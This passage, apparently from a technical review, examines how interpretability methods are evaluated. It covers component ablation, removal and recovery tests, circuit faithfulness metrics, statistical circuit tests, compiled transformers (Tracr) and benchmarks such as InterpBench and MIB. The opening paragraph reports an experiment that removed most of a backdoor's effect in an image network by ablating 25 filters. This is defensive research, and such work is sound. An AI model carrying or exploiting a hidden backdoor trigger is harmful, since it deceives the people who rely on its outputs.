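A random set would almost never contain all 25 of these filters, so the regression was fitted without direct evidence of what ablating them together would do. The result also makes it unlikely that the edit just stopped the network from recognising airplanes, because a tenth of the ordinary test images show them. The researchers knew that the backdoor existed, but not which filters implemented it. The experiment therefore shows that ablating these 25 filters removes most of the backdoor's effect, but not that they are the only filters involved or that all 25 are needed.

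Another edit also worked on a different kind of input from the one used to choose it. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, often misclassifies an object if someone attaches a misleading word such as "taxi" to it. Shah and colleagues used images with words added by computer to choose 300 components to ablate. Ablating them raised accuracy from 54% to 86% on photographs of objects with real written labels.

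A successful edit doesn't always identify the cause of an error. Ablating three of the ResNet-50's 22,720 filters corrected a picture of a ballpoint pen that the network had classified as a keyboard. Similar edits could correct every misclassified image in the ImageNet validation set, one at a time, with a median accuracy loss of at most 0.2%. Edits could also make correct predictions wrong. If ablating a few filters can change almost any prediction, finding such filters is weak evidence that they caused the original one. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the link between locating a behaviour and editing it is disputed, and cite Hase and colleagues' finding that locating a fact in a language model does not necessarily help to edit it.

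### Tests that use only the ranking

Many researchers use simpler tests that need only the order of the components' scores. In a removal test, they ablate the highest-scoring components first and record how quickly the model loses the right answer. In a recovery test, they ablate everything except the highest-scoring components and record how much of the answer remains. Neither test depends on the size of the scores, so neither can detect an error like the tenfold inflation above.

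*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) used both tests to evaluate a new attribution method, LTP. LTP starts from the direction in the residual stream that favours the target word and carries it backwards through a linear approximation of the network. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the direction that reaches it. The method needs one forward and one backward pass in total to score every component.

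The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on the Mary-and-John task. The removal and recovery scores are the average probability of the right name as the number of selected components grows, given as a percentage of the intact model's probability. A good ranking should score low on removal and high on recovery, and the total is the difference between the two.

| Ranking | Removal | Recovery | Total |
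|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 21.85 | 27.54 | 5.69 |
| Neurons by activation size | 0.87 | 27.53 | 26.66 |
| Plain gradient | 0.00 | 30.95 | 30.95 |
| Attribution patching | 0.00 | 84.39 | 84.39 |
| LTP | 0.00 | 86.87 | 86.87 |
| Heads by activation size | 0.15 | 93.07 | 92.92 |

The removal test hardly separates the methods, because every ranking except the random one scores below 1. Ranking neurons by activation size passes it easily, but does no better than a random order on recovery. A likely reason is that zeroing a few very active components can disrupt the model whatever the task, so any method that finds them scores well on the removal test.

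The recovery test separates the methods, but the best score comes from ranking heads by the size of their activations, which does not take into account the word the model is predicting. This baseline ranks only heads, while LTP ranks heads and neurons together, so the scores may not be fully comparable. Even so, a high score on this test does not show that a method has traced the computation behind a particular answer.

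The order of the methods also depends on the model, as the totals for the same task show.

| Model | Random order | Heads by activation size | Attribution patching | LTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.69 | 92.92 | 84.39 | 86.87 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.60 | 90.86 | 76.30 | 127.16 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.92 | 82.45 | 32.25 | 54.91 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.23 | 76.43 | 54.06 | 126.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.33 | 94.37 | 104.50 | 172.15 |
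| GPT-2 Large | 5.75 | 75.28 | 142.03 | 112.31 |

LTP has the highest total in three models, activation size in two and attribution patching in one. Activation size beats attribution patching in four of the six.

Totals above 100 are also a problem, because they mean that the partly ablated model, on average, gives the right name a higher probability than the intact model does. This happens when a ranking puts components that raise that probability first and components that lower it last. In Llama-3.1, restoring the components that LTP ranked highest raised the probability to over 140% of its normal value, and it fell again as components that lower it were restored. Jantsch and colleagues regard the early rise as a sign of precision. But if faithfulness means reproducing the model's behaviour, 140% is an error just as 60% is, and a test that gives higher scores for exceeding 100% favours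 rankings that leave out part of the mechanism.

LTP's settings can also change its total by more than the choice of method does. LTP divides credit between two pathways in each MLP layer, normally in equal shares. Giving the gating pathway 90% of the credit instead raised the Llama-3.1 total from about 88 to 153. The model's computation was the same in both cases, so at least one setting must misrepresent it, and the test cannot show which.

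Jantsch and colleagues also compared the LTP scores directly with measured effects, which is more informative. They patched each of Llama-3.1's 1,024 heads separately and found a correlation of 0.80 between the effects and the scores. The two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, which they attribute to about 900 heads with almost no effect, whose order is mostly noise. These results are good evidence that LTP finds the heads that matter individually on this task, although patching heads one at a time can still miss backups.

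### Beyond additive scores

Shah and colleagues suggest replacing the linear formula with one that lets components interact. For the two redundant components, one extra term is enough, as in the earlier formula 10(a + b − ab). The number of terms makes this difficult in a real network, since the ResNet-50's 22,720 filters form about 258 million pairs.

Related work suggests that more flexible formulas can predict better. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) compares linear predictors with kernel methods, which can represent interactions without listing them all. The kernel methods had lower errors whether they were fitted to 20% or 80% of the data. The paper attributes a model's performance to its training tasks rather than to its components, so it does not show how much COAR would gain.

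Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, object to COAR's additive assumption. They studied transformers that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in collider experiments, where the pattern formed by two or three particles can matter more than any single particle. For each jet, they made 50,000 small random changes to the particles' measured properties and trained a small nonlinear network to predict how the classifier's output would respond. They used this network's derivatives to estimate how strongly pairs and triplets of particles interact.

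Laatu and colleagues tested the predictions on 10,000 new input changes per jet. For an ordinary transformer with one block, the median R² was 1.00 to three digits, but with eight blocks it fell to between 0.85 and 0.88, depending on the type of jet. For a transformer designed for particle data, it stayed at about 0.99. Even a nonlinear formula can therefore miss a noticeable part of a deeper network's response, and the interactions derived from it are less trustworthy in such cases. Despite the paper's title, they changed the inputs and not the network's components, so it remains open whether the same approach would predict ablations.

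The other obstacle is compute, because COAR needs tens of thousands of runs for every new example. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) avoids this problem for input sources, such as passages of text given to a language model. Its method learns a single function that estimates the scores for any example from the model's attention weights, so a new example takes little compute. If researchers built a similar function for components, they would have to test it on new examples as well as new ablations.

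## What does dividing the network into groups or stages test?

A network with thousands of components has too many combinations to test. Dividing it into four groups leaves only 15 combinations to ablate, each of which takes one run per example. Researchers divide networks into non-overlapping groups of components, into a circuit and everything else, or into stages that run one after another.

### Groups of components

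As before, the predicted drop from ablating a group is the sum of its members' scores. Suppose A and B are the redundant pair from earlier, which together add 10 to the output if either is on. C adds 6 and D subtracts 4. The output is 12 with everything on and 0 with everything off, and the Shapley scores are 5, 5, 6 and −4.

| Groups | Sum of scores in each group | Drop after ablating each group | Total minus the sum of the drops |
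|---|---|---|---|
| {A}, {B}, {C}, {D} | 5, 5, 6, −4 | 0, 0, 6, −4 | 10 |
| {A, C}, {B, D} | 11, 1 | 6, −4 | 10 |
| {A, B}, {C, D} | 10, 2 | 10, 2 | 0 |
| {A, B, C, D} | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The last column is the interaction between the groups. For two groups G and H,

interaction = drop(G and H) − drop(G) − drop(H)

This is positive when the groups can substitute for each other, and negative when the output requires both. In the table, it disappears once A and B are in the same group, and the scores then predict each group's drop correctly.

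But the test can't detect errors inside a group. The scores (15, −5, −4, 6) also give group sums of 10 and 2, even though they swap the scores for C and D. Grouping C and D together also makes them look unimportant, because their contributions of 6 and −4 mostly cancel, leaving a total of 2.

A very fine grouping can hide a different cancellation. Suppose we change C and D so that they add 10 only when both are on. The total is now 20, and ablating the four components one at a time gives drops of 0, 0, 10 and 10, which also add up to 20. The leftover is zero even though every component interacts with another, because the interaction of +10 between A and B cancels the −10 between C and D. To find these interactions, the analyst has to test the pairs separately.

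Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, developed a pairwise test for input features. For each pair they compute

f(both present) − f(only the first) − f(only the second) + f(neither)

This is the interaction defined above with the sign reversed. If it isn't zero, no sum of a function of the first feature and a function of the second can reproduce the output. They measure it once with all the other features present and once with all of them at the baseline, then average the squares of the two results, scaled by how far the features moved. There are far too many mixtures of present and baseline features to test, so they assume that these mixtures don't create large interactions of their own. Finally, they merge overlapping pairs into groups that share no features.

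Under their set attribution axiom, if the output is a sum of functions, each of which depends on its own group of features and is zero at the baseline, each group's score must equal the value of its function. For x₁x₂ + x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4 and a baseline of zero, the first two features together must get 6 and the third must get 4. Integrated gradients satisfies the axiom if we add up its scores within each group. In this example it gives the first two features 3 each, but the axiom doesn't specify how to divide the 6.

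A group's score differs from its interaction. Suppose "bad" and "awful" each lower a sentiment score by 4 on their own, and lower it by 5 together. The pair's score is −5, but the four-part formula gives an interaction of −5 + 4 + 4 + 0 = 3. Tsang and colleagues criticise methods that report the interaction as the attribution, because readers could take the positive number to mean that the two words make the text more favourable.

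The same arithmetic works for components if their on/off switches replace the features, although the paper doesn't test this. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, which is manageable. Merging is a bigger problem, because if A interacts with B and B with C, all three join one group, and most components in a trained network probably interact at least slightly. The groups then depend on the threshold below which the analyst ignores an interaction. If it is too low, the whole network becomes one group and the test reduces to the sum check.

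### A circuit and everything else

Circuit researchers divide the network into the circuit and a much larger remainder. Wang and colleagues judged their Mary-and-John circuit by three criteria, each of which requires a different ablation.

| Property | What the analyst ablates | Result if the circuit has the property |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Everything outside the circuit | The output stays close to the intact model's |
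| Circuit completeness | The same components in the circuit and in the full model | The circuit and the full model still behave alike |
| Minimality | One part of the circuit at a time, with everything outside already ablated | The output changes each time |

The redundant pair shows why one criterion is not enough. A circuit containing only A is faithful, since it outputs 10, and minimal, since removing A leaves nothing. But it is not complete, because ablating A reduces the circuit's output to 0 while the full network still outputs 10. A circuit containing both A and B is faithful and complete, but it fails this simple test of minimality because either one can be removed without changing the output. Backup heads therefore create a conflict between completeness and minimality.

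Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, define faithfulness for circuits made of edges, the connections between components. They run the model on an ordinary prompt and on a corrupted one that calls for a different answer, such as "The key on the cabinet" instead of "The keys on the cabinet". Each component v then receives

input to v = Σ_u [ i_uv · z_u + (1 − i_uv) · z′_u ]

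where i_uv is 1 if the edge from u to v is in the circuit and 0 otherwise, z′_u is u's output on the corrupted prompt, and z_u is its output in the current run. This z_u can differ from u's value in the intact model, because u may itself have received corrupted inputs. If b is the intact model's performance, b′ its performance on the corrupted prompt and m the circuit's performance, faithfulness is (m − b′)/(b − b′). With b = 4, b′ = 0 and m = 3, it is 0.75.

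Circuit completeness is harder to measure. Wang and colleagues compared the circuit with the model under random ablations, but Hanna and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation and that nobody knows which random ablations are sensible. Hanna and colleagues tried to make their own circuits complete by choosing edges with large positive or negative scores, to include components that work against the right answer, but they didn't test whether this succeeded.

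### How the ablation changes the score

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, 2024) remeasured the circuit with other reasonable ablations, and some results were above 100% or below 0%.

They list six choices behind any such figure: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or connections, what value to insert, which word positions to include, whether to remove the normal signal or restore it to a corrupted run, and whether to intervene on the circuit or the rest of the model. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made all six choices the same way.

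For the Mary-and-John circuit, several of these choices changed the result:

- Ablating connections gave much higher scores than ablating whole heads. When the ablation also respected the word positions in the circuit, the median was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because it is the closest match to what Wang and colleagues had claimed.
- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
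- Ablating at every word position, instead of only the positions outside the circuit, lowered the score.
- Calculating the mean from more prompts raised the score.

The measured recovery also depended on the method of averaging. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100%. But the recoveries on the separate prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages. Averaging the recoveries on separate prompts gave substantially higher figures for their circuit, and recovery on a few prompts reached tens of thousands of percent. A ratio of averages near 100% can therefore come from a circuit that overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others, and Miller and colleagues recommend reporting worst cases as well as averages.

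Other circuits were also sensitive to the type of ablation. One published circuit helps a Pythia model recall which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean ablation of the whole model left about a third of the answers correct, as expected from guessing. Resample ablation left none correct, because the inserted activations came from an athlete in a different sport and promoted a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation. Its discoverers wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find every component involved, so this score doesn't refute their claim.

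Some of these choices have a right answer. If an analyst describes a circuit as a set of connections, the test should ablate connections. Other choices depend on the question. Zero ablation is appropriate if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation is appropriate if the circuit only has to choose between the names. Even in a network built by hand, a connection can be necessary under one ablation and unnecessary under another. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation is part of the definition of the task. On this view, a faithfulness score is still useful evidence, but only for a claim that specifies the ablation.

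One response is to report several measurements. CircuitKIT, a library by Seth and colleagues, runs six diagnostics on each circuit instead of giving a single faithfulness score. This shows where the diagnostics disagree, but an analyst still has to decide which one matches the claim.

### Why overlap with a known circuit is a poor substitute

Some researchers avoid these problems by comparing a new circuit with one already worked out by hand. Hanna and colleagues show that a circuit can share many components with the hand-derived one and still fail to reproduce the behaviour.

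They studied circuits from edge attribution patching, which applies the gradient shortcut described earlier to connections. Earlier work had found that its circuits overlapped heavily with hand-made ones. But on a task where GPT-2 small must choose a verb that agrees with "keys", its circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. Other methods did better partly because they scored the connection between the word embeddings and the first MLP layer highly. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so one missing edge hardly affects overlap, even if the circuit can't work without it.

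For each task, the researchers then took the smallest circuit they had found with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 and ran it on the other tasks. They measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. Over all pairs, the correlation between overlap and faithfulness on the other task was 0.86, but much of this comes from easy cases, where circuits share almost everything or almost nothing.

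Overlap was much less informative in the middle of the range. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming an object's category, such as "gems" for diamonds, had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. A single overlap figure cannot predict both results. The category circuit was also much larger, which probably helped it on other tasks.

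Measuring overlap with a trusted reference circuit would reveal missing components that faithfulness can't detect, but the reference may itself be wrong or incomplete.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

There is no obvious threshold for whether a faithfulness of 0.87 is high enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) therefore turned the criteria into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Each test rejects a null hypothesis if the data would be unlikely under it, using a 5% significance level.

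Three of the tests set an ideal standard:

- **Equivalence.** The null hypothesis is that the circuit scores higher than the full model on between 40% and 60% of examples.
- **Independence.** The null hypothesis is that once the circuit is ablated, the remainder's score on an example has no statistical relationship with the intact model's score.
- **Minimality.** The researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its new edges and record the change in the score. Many repetitions show how much an irrelevant edge typically matters. For each edge in the original circuit, the null hypothesis is that removing it has a larger effect than removing an irrelevant edge more than 90% of the time.

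In all three tests, a circuit passes if the test does not reject the null hypothesis. A pass may therefore mean only that the test had too little data to find a fault. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real failures.

The equivalence test also doesn't measure the size of the differences. A circuit that scores 5 too high on half the examples and 5 too low on the other half would pass, while one that always scores 0.01 too low would fail, even if its faithfulness is high.

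Two easier tests compare the circuit with random circuits. In the sufficiency test, the circuit has to be more faithful than at least 90% of them. In the partial necessity test, ablating the circuit has to do more damage than ablating a random one of the same size. Here the null hypothesis is that the circuit is no better than this threshold, so a pass requires positive evidence. The random circuits can come from the rest of the model or from the whole model. The choice matters because circuits drawn from the whole model may include parts of the circuit under test.

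Shi and colleagues tested two circuits built by hand and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, the greater-than circuit completes a date range with a later year, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

| Test | Two built circuits | Induction | Mary-and-John | Greater-than | Docstring |
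|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Partial necessity, random circuits from the remainder | | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Partial necessity, random circuits from the whole model | | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

No circuit from a trained model passed all three ideal tests. The induction circuit came closest, but it, like the docstring circuit, comes from a very small transformer. The failures on minimality were large. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit and about a fifth of those in the Mary-and-John circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

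The circuits were still far better than chance. The circuits for Mary-and-John and greater-than were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits 30% as large as the model. Even a perfect circuit would not outperform random circuits above some size, because a large enough random circuit will usually contain it.

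The type of ablation affected these tests too. When the researchers inserted activations from a similar prompt, ablating the whole model did less damage on the Mary-and-John and greater-than tasks than ablating the circuit alone. This pattern disappeared with zero ablation. It may have arisen because replacing everything gives the model's answer to the other prompt, while components that oppose the right answer stay active when only the circuit is replaced. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

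### Successive stages

A description of how a circuit works can be wrong even when the circuit is faithful. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) test such descriptions in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* by dividing the network into successive stages and writing a simple program for each.

The program works with symbols, such as true and false, while the network works with vectors. The analyst therefore needs two translations at each cut, one from activations to symbols and one from symbols back to activations. The researchers state four requirements, which they call axioms.

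| Axiom | What the analyst runs | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Component equivalence | The program for one stage, starting from the network's own state before it | The network's state after that stage |
| Prefix equivalence | The programs for all stages up to that point, starting from the input | The network's state after that stage |
| Component replaceability | The network with one stage replaced by its program | The intact network's answer |
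| Prefix replaceability | The network with all stages up to that point replaced | The intact network's answer |

For each axiom, ε is the largest acceptable proportion of inputs on which the two results differ. Palumbo and colleagues estimate it from test inputs and report the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, so ε is above zero even when the two results match on every test input.

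A small example shows why the answer alone is not enough. Suppose that a network first adds 3 to its input and then doubles the result. An analyst describes it wrongly, as doubling the input and then adding 6. For an input of 1, the four possible combinations give:

| First stage | Second stage | State between stages | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Network | 4 | 8 |
| Description | Description | 2 | 8 |
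| Description | Network | 2 | 4 |
| Network | Description | 4 | 10 |

Both the network and the description compute 2x + 6, so they agree on every input because the errors in the two stages cancel. Comparing the states between the stages reveals the errors, and so does replacing either stage alone.

This check works only if the translation is fixed. Otherwise, an analyst could translate the network's 4 into the description's 2 by subtracting 3 and doubling, and the wrong description would pass every test. Palumbo and colleagues discuss a similar pair of models, one using x internally and the other 1/x. Allowing only linear translations separates those two, but it wouldn't help here because subtracting 3 and doubling is linear apart from a constant. Palumbo and colleagues accept that the axioms don't assess the translations, and argue that an analyst should prefer a description that needs little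 translation.

### A worse description with a better final score

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer they had trained on 2-SAT, a logic problem. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₁", and the model decides whether some assignment of true and false to five variables satisfies all of them. It was right 99.76% of the time.

They described the model in three stages. The first block parses the formula into a list of clauses. In the second block, 34 neurons evaluate the formula under various assignments. Finally, the model answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough.

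The first stage matched the program perfectly when the researchers ignored the order of the two variables in a clause, but replacing the stage with the program still changed up to 4.2% of the model's answers. Although the clauses were right, translating them back into activations left out details that later layers used. Matching a stage's symbols therefore doesn't show that those symbols contain everything the rest of the network needs.

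For the second stage, they compared two descriptions of the neurons. The simple one lists assignments for each neuron and predicts that the neuron will be active if any of them satisfies the formula. The other uses small decision trees, which can also represent assignments that make a neuron less active.

| Check of the second stage | Decision trees | Simple lists |
|---|---|---|
| ε for the neurons' states | 0.182 | 0.309 |
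| ε for the final answer with the first two stages replaced | 0.0128 | 0.0029 |

The simple lists were much worse at predicting the neurons but better at preserving the answer. An analyst who checked only the answer would have chosen the less accurate description. The lists probably preserved the answer despite their errors because several neurons recognise the same formula and one strong activation is enough, so an error about one neuron often doesn't matter.

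The good final scores also depended on a setting in the translation. The researchers counted a neuron as active above 0.5, but inserted an activation of 2 when the program predicted it was active. Without this amplification, ε for the final answer rose to about 0.249 for the decision trees and 0.135 for the simple lists. A list of true and false values doesn't capture how moderate activations in several neurons may add up to a decision in the real model.

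Their second case was a transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. Nanda and colleagues had earlier concluded that it converts the numbers into sines and cosines, combines them with trigonometric identities, and picks the answer with the largest resulting sum. These intermediate values are continuous, so the analyst can't expect an exact match and has to decide which values count as equal.

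Palumbo and colleagues treated two second-stage states as equal if they had the same effect on everything downstream, and every test input matched. When they rounded the values to one decimal place and compared those, ε for the second stage was 1. The first rule is looser. It ignores differences that don't affect the answer, but it also makes the stage check more like a check of the answer. The result supports the trigonometric account but doesn't show that it gives the internal values accurately.

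### Errors that build up or stay hidden

Testing each stage separately does not show how well the whole description works. If each of ten stages is wrong on 5% of inputs, the combined description could be wrong on up to 50% of inputs, or about 40% if the errors are independent. With 20 stages, the upper bound reaches 100% and is uninformative. Palumbo and colleagues therefore require the prefix tests, which let early errors carry through to later stages.

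Testing by stages can also miss errors in components that work in parallel. Suppose two parallel components calculate the same thing and the analyst has described both wrongly. Replacing one with its description may leave the answer unchanged, because the other still supplies the right information. Replacing both at once would reveal the error. Palumbo and colleagues propose an axiom that covers every combination of replacements, but they have no efficient way to test it. Merging the two components into one stage makes the test practical again, but the test then no longer checks each component's description separately.

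## How do attribution methods perform on networks whose circuits are known?

A circuit worked out by hand can be an unreliable standard for judging attribution methods. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) used resample ablations to check the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small. Ablating the first MLP layer changed the answer in 99.9% of cases, but the circuit leaves that layer out because Wang and colleagues did not study it. Some components outside the circuit also had larger effects than some inside it. To get a more reliable standard, researchers build networks whose circuits they choose in advance, then test whether attribution methods can find those circuits.

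### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose two kinds of instruction correspond to a transformer's two kinds of layer. An elementwise instruction changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. A select-aggregate instruction selects certain positions and averages their values, as an attention head does.

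The main example computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". It first marks each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, then averages the marks up to each position.

| Letter | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. Draw a graph of the program's operations.
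2. Work out which values each operation can produce.
3. Translate each operation separately into an MLP or attention block.
4. Assign the blocks to layers in an order that respects their dependencies.
5. Give each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The compiled network for this example has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the fraction. A single MLP layer computes the marks and a single attention head computes the fraction. The other two layers do nothing, so the circuit is known exactly.

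But compiled networks look very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share a dimension. To make them more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a projection that compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with all the other weights frozen. A compressed network for sorting numbers was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 means the same direction. Although the training penalised differences at every layer, the compressed network seemed to store each position in the sorted list as a single number, while the original used a separate dimension for each possible position. The original program was therefore no longer an exact reference for checking attributions in the compressed network.

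### Training a network to match the program

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues instead train a new network to behave like the compiled one when activations are swapped. An interchange intervention runs a model on a base input b, but gives one component the activation it would have on a source input s. This is a resample ablation with a chosen source. The researchers first decide which heads and MLP layers in the new network should correspond to which parts of the compiled one. Then they train with three losses:

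- **Interchange loss.** They pick a part of the compiled network, swap in its value from s, and make the same swap in the corresponding component of the new network. The loss measures the difference between the two outputs.
- **Strictness loss.** They pick a component of the new network that corresponds to nothing in the compiled one, and swap in its value from s. The loss measures how far the output is from the correct answer for b.
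- **Behaviour loss.** They run the new network on b without any swap. The loss again measures the distance from the correct answer.

An earlier method, interchange intervention training, has no strictness loss. The new version is called strict interchange intervention training, or SIIT. To see why the extra loss matters, suppose that the program computes 3x + 2 and the network has three components, A, B and C, each of which outputs x. Only A is meant to be in the circuit, but the network's output is 3A + 2 + B − C. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 4, the swaps give:

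| Component swapped | Correct output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| A | 14 | 14 |
| B | 5 | 8 |

The behaviour loss covers the first row and the interchange loss covers the second, and both losses are zero. Only the strictness loss penalises the third row.

When networks were trained on 16 tasks without the strictness loss, components outside the intended circuit often affected the output. When networks were trained on the same tasks with this loss, swapping any one of these components changed the output at most 9% of the time in one network and at most 4% of the time in the rest.

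### How certain is the answer key?

These 16 networks were trained with a strictness loss that swaps one component outside the circuit at a time, so it would not penalize two components that back each other up. For the 69 networks added later, the researchers selected each outside component with 50% probability and swapped all the selected ones together to discourage such backups. They also added the three losses together instead of updating the weights after each one, which made training more stable.

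The 16 original networks give some reason for concern. If a circuit fully accounted for a network's output, replacing the components outside it would ideally change nothing. When the researchers replaced all of those components at once with their average activations, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%, with a median of 90%. On the task of computing the fraction of "x", no output stayed within 0.05 of the original and only 84% stayed within 0.25, which is a large error for a number between 0 and 1.

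Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues point out that replacing many activations at once can disrupt any network. Alternatively, the components outside the circuit may jointly contribute something that single swaps don't reveal. In a few networks, zeroing components one at a time also showed that some outside the circuit had large effects, although replacing each with its average did not. The researchers accept that their circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that zero ablation is widely considered unreliable. InterpBench's circuits are therefore much more certain than hand-derived ones, but less certain than the original compiled program.

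### InterpBench and its realism

InterpBench contains 86 of these networks. One performs a simplified version of the Mary-and-John task, and 85 come from compiled programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from Thurnherr and Scheurer's *TracrBench* (2024). A language model correctly generated 49 of the 121 programs in TracrBench, and the researchers wrote the rest by hand. The tasks are small and algorithmic, such as removing repeated tokens, flagging spam keywords, cubing numbers or testing whether they are prime. The networks have up to four heads per layer, so some heads can lie outside the circuit.

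The researchers offer two main pieces of evidence that the networks are realistic. First, for the task of computing the fraction of "x", they compared the weight distributions of the SIIT network and the compiled one with that of an ordinarily trained network. The KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.16 for the SIIT network and 6.87 for the compiled one. However, this comparison ignores how the weights are arranged, so shuffling the weights in a matrix would not change the result even though it would destroy the computation.

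The second piece of evidence is more relevant to attribution. The researchers ran an automatic circuit-finding method on all three kinds of network, ablated everything it rejected, and recorded the remaining accuracy at a range of thresholds. Averaged over five tasks, the SIIT networks' accuracies correlated at 0.80 with those of ordinarily trained networks, compared with 0.57 for compiled networks. Networks trained without the strictness loss reached 0.86. Forcing a network to keep its computation inside the circuit may therefore make it slightly less like an ordinarily trained one, although the researchers consider the difference too small to interpret.

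*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) cautiously describes InterpBench's networks as "claimed to be more realistic" than compiled ones.

### Scoring a method against the true edges

A circuit-finding method gives each edge a score. The standard way to compare these scores with the true circuit is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the proportion of true edges accepted against the proportion of false edges accepted as the threshold for accepting an edge is lowered.

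The area under this curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen true edge has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. For example, suppose two true edges score 9 and 4, and three false edges score 6, 2 and 1. The true edge has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a true and a false edge, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. Like the removal and recovery tests, AUROC uses only the order of the scores.

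Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues compared five methods on their 16 original networks:

- **ACDC** works backwards from the output, ablates one edge at a time and drops the edge if this changes the output too little.
- **Subnetwork probing** uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, with a penalty for keeping many. An edgewise version learns which edges to keep.
- **Edge attribution patching** is the gradient shortcut applied to edges. A second version uses integrated gradients.

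ACDC performed slightly better. The table gives the probability that a random AUROC from ACDC's 16 results is higher than a random one from the other method's, so 0.5 means no difference.

| Compared with ACDC | Probability that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Edgewise subnetwork probing | 0.54 | 0.03 |

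An earlier comparison, which relied partly on hand-derived circuits, found no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, so testing on known circuits helped to show a difference between them. ACDC's advantage over the edgewise version of subnetwork probing is statistically significant but very small.

Edge attribution patching's poor result may partly reflect how InterpBench's networks were trained. The researchers found that gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every swap in the validation data gave the right output. ACDC doesn't use gradients, so small gradients would not affect it. If that explanation is right, the methods might rank differently on networks trained in the ordinary way.

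### Known edges and faithfulness side by side

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods on both constructed and ordinarily trained networks. Its circuit track uses four language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The tasks are the Mary-and-John task, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object mentioned in the prompt, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. Each prompt is paired with a fixed counterfactual prompt, which supplies the replacement activations.

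For these models, the benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Let f(k) be the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a fraction k of the edges, where 1 means that it gives the full model's logit difference. The two metrics are

performance ratio = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

model distance = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

A high performance ratio means that the circuits strongly favour the right answer, while a low model distance means that they behave like the full model. If f is 0.5 for half of the range of circuit sizes and 1.5 for the other half, the performance ratio is 1 and the model distance is 0.5. A method whose circuits always match the model would also have a performance ratio of 1, but its model distance would be 0.

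Mueller and colleagues found that edge attribution patching with integrated gradients over the inputs was generally the best method on both metrics. A version that integrates over activations was competitive on model distance but slower.

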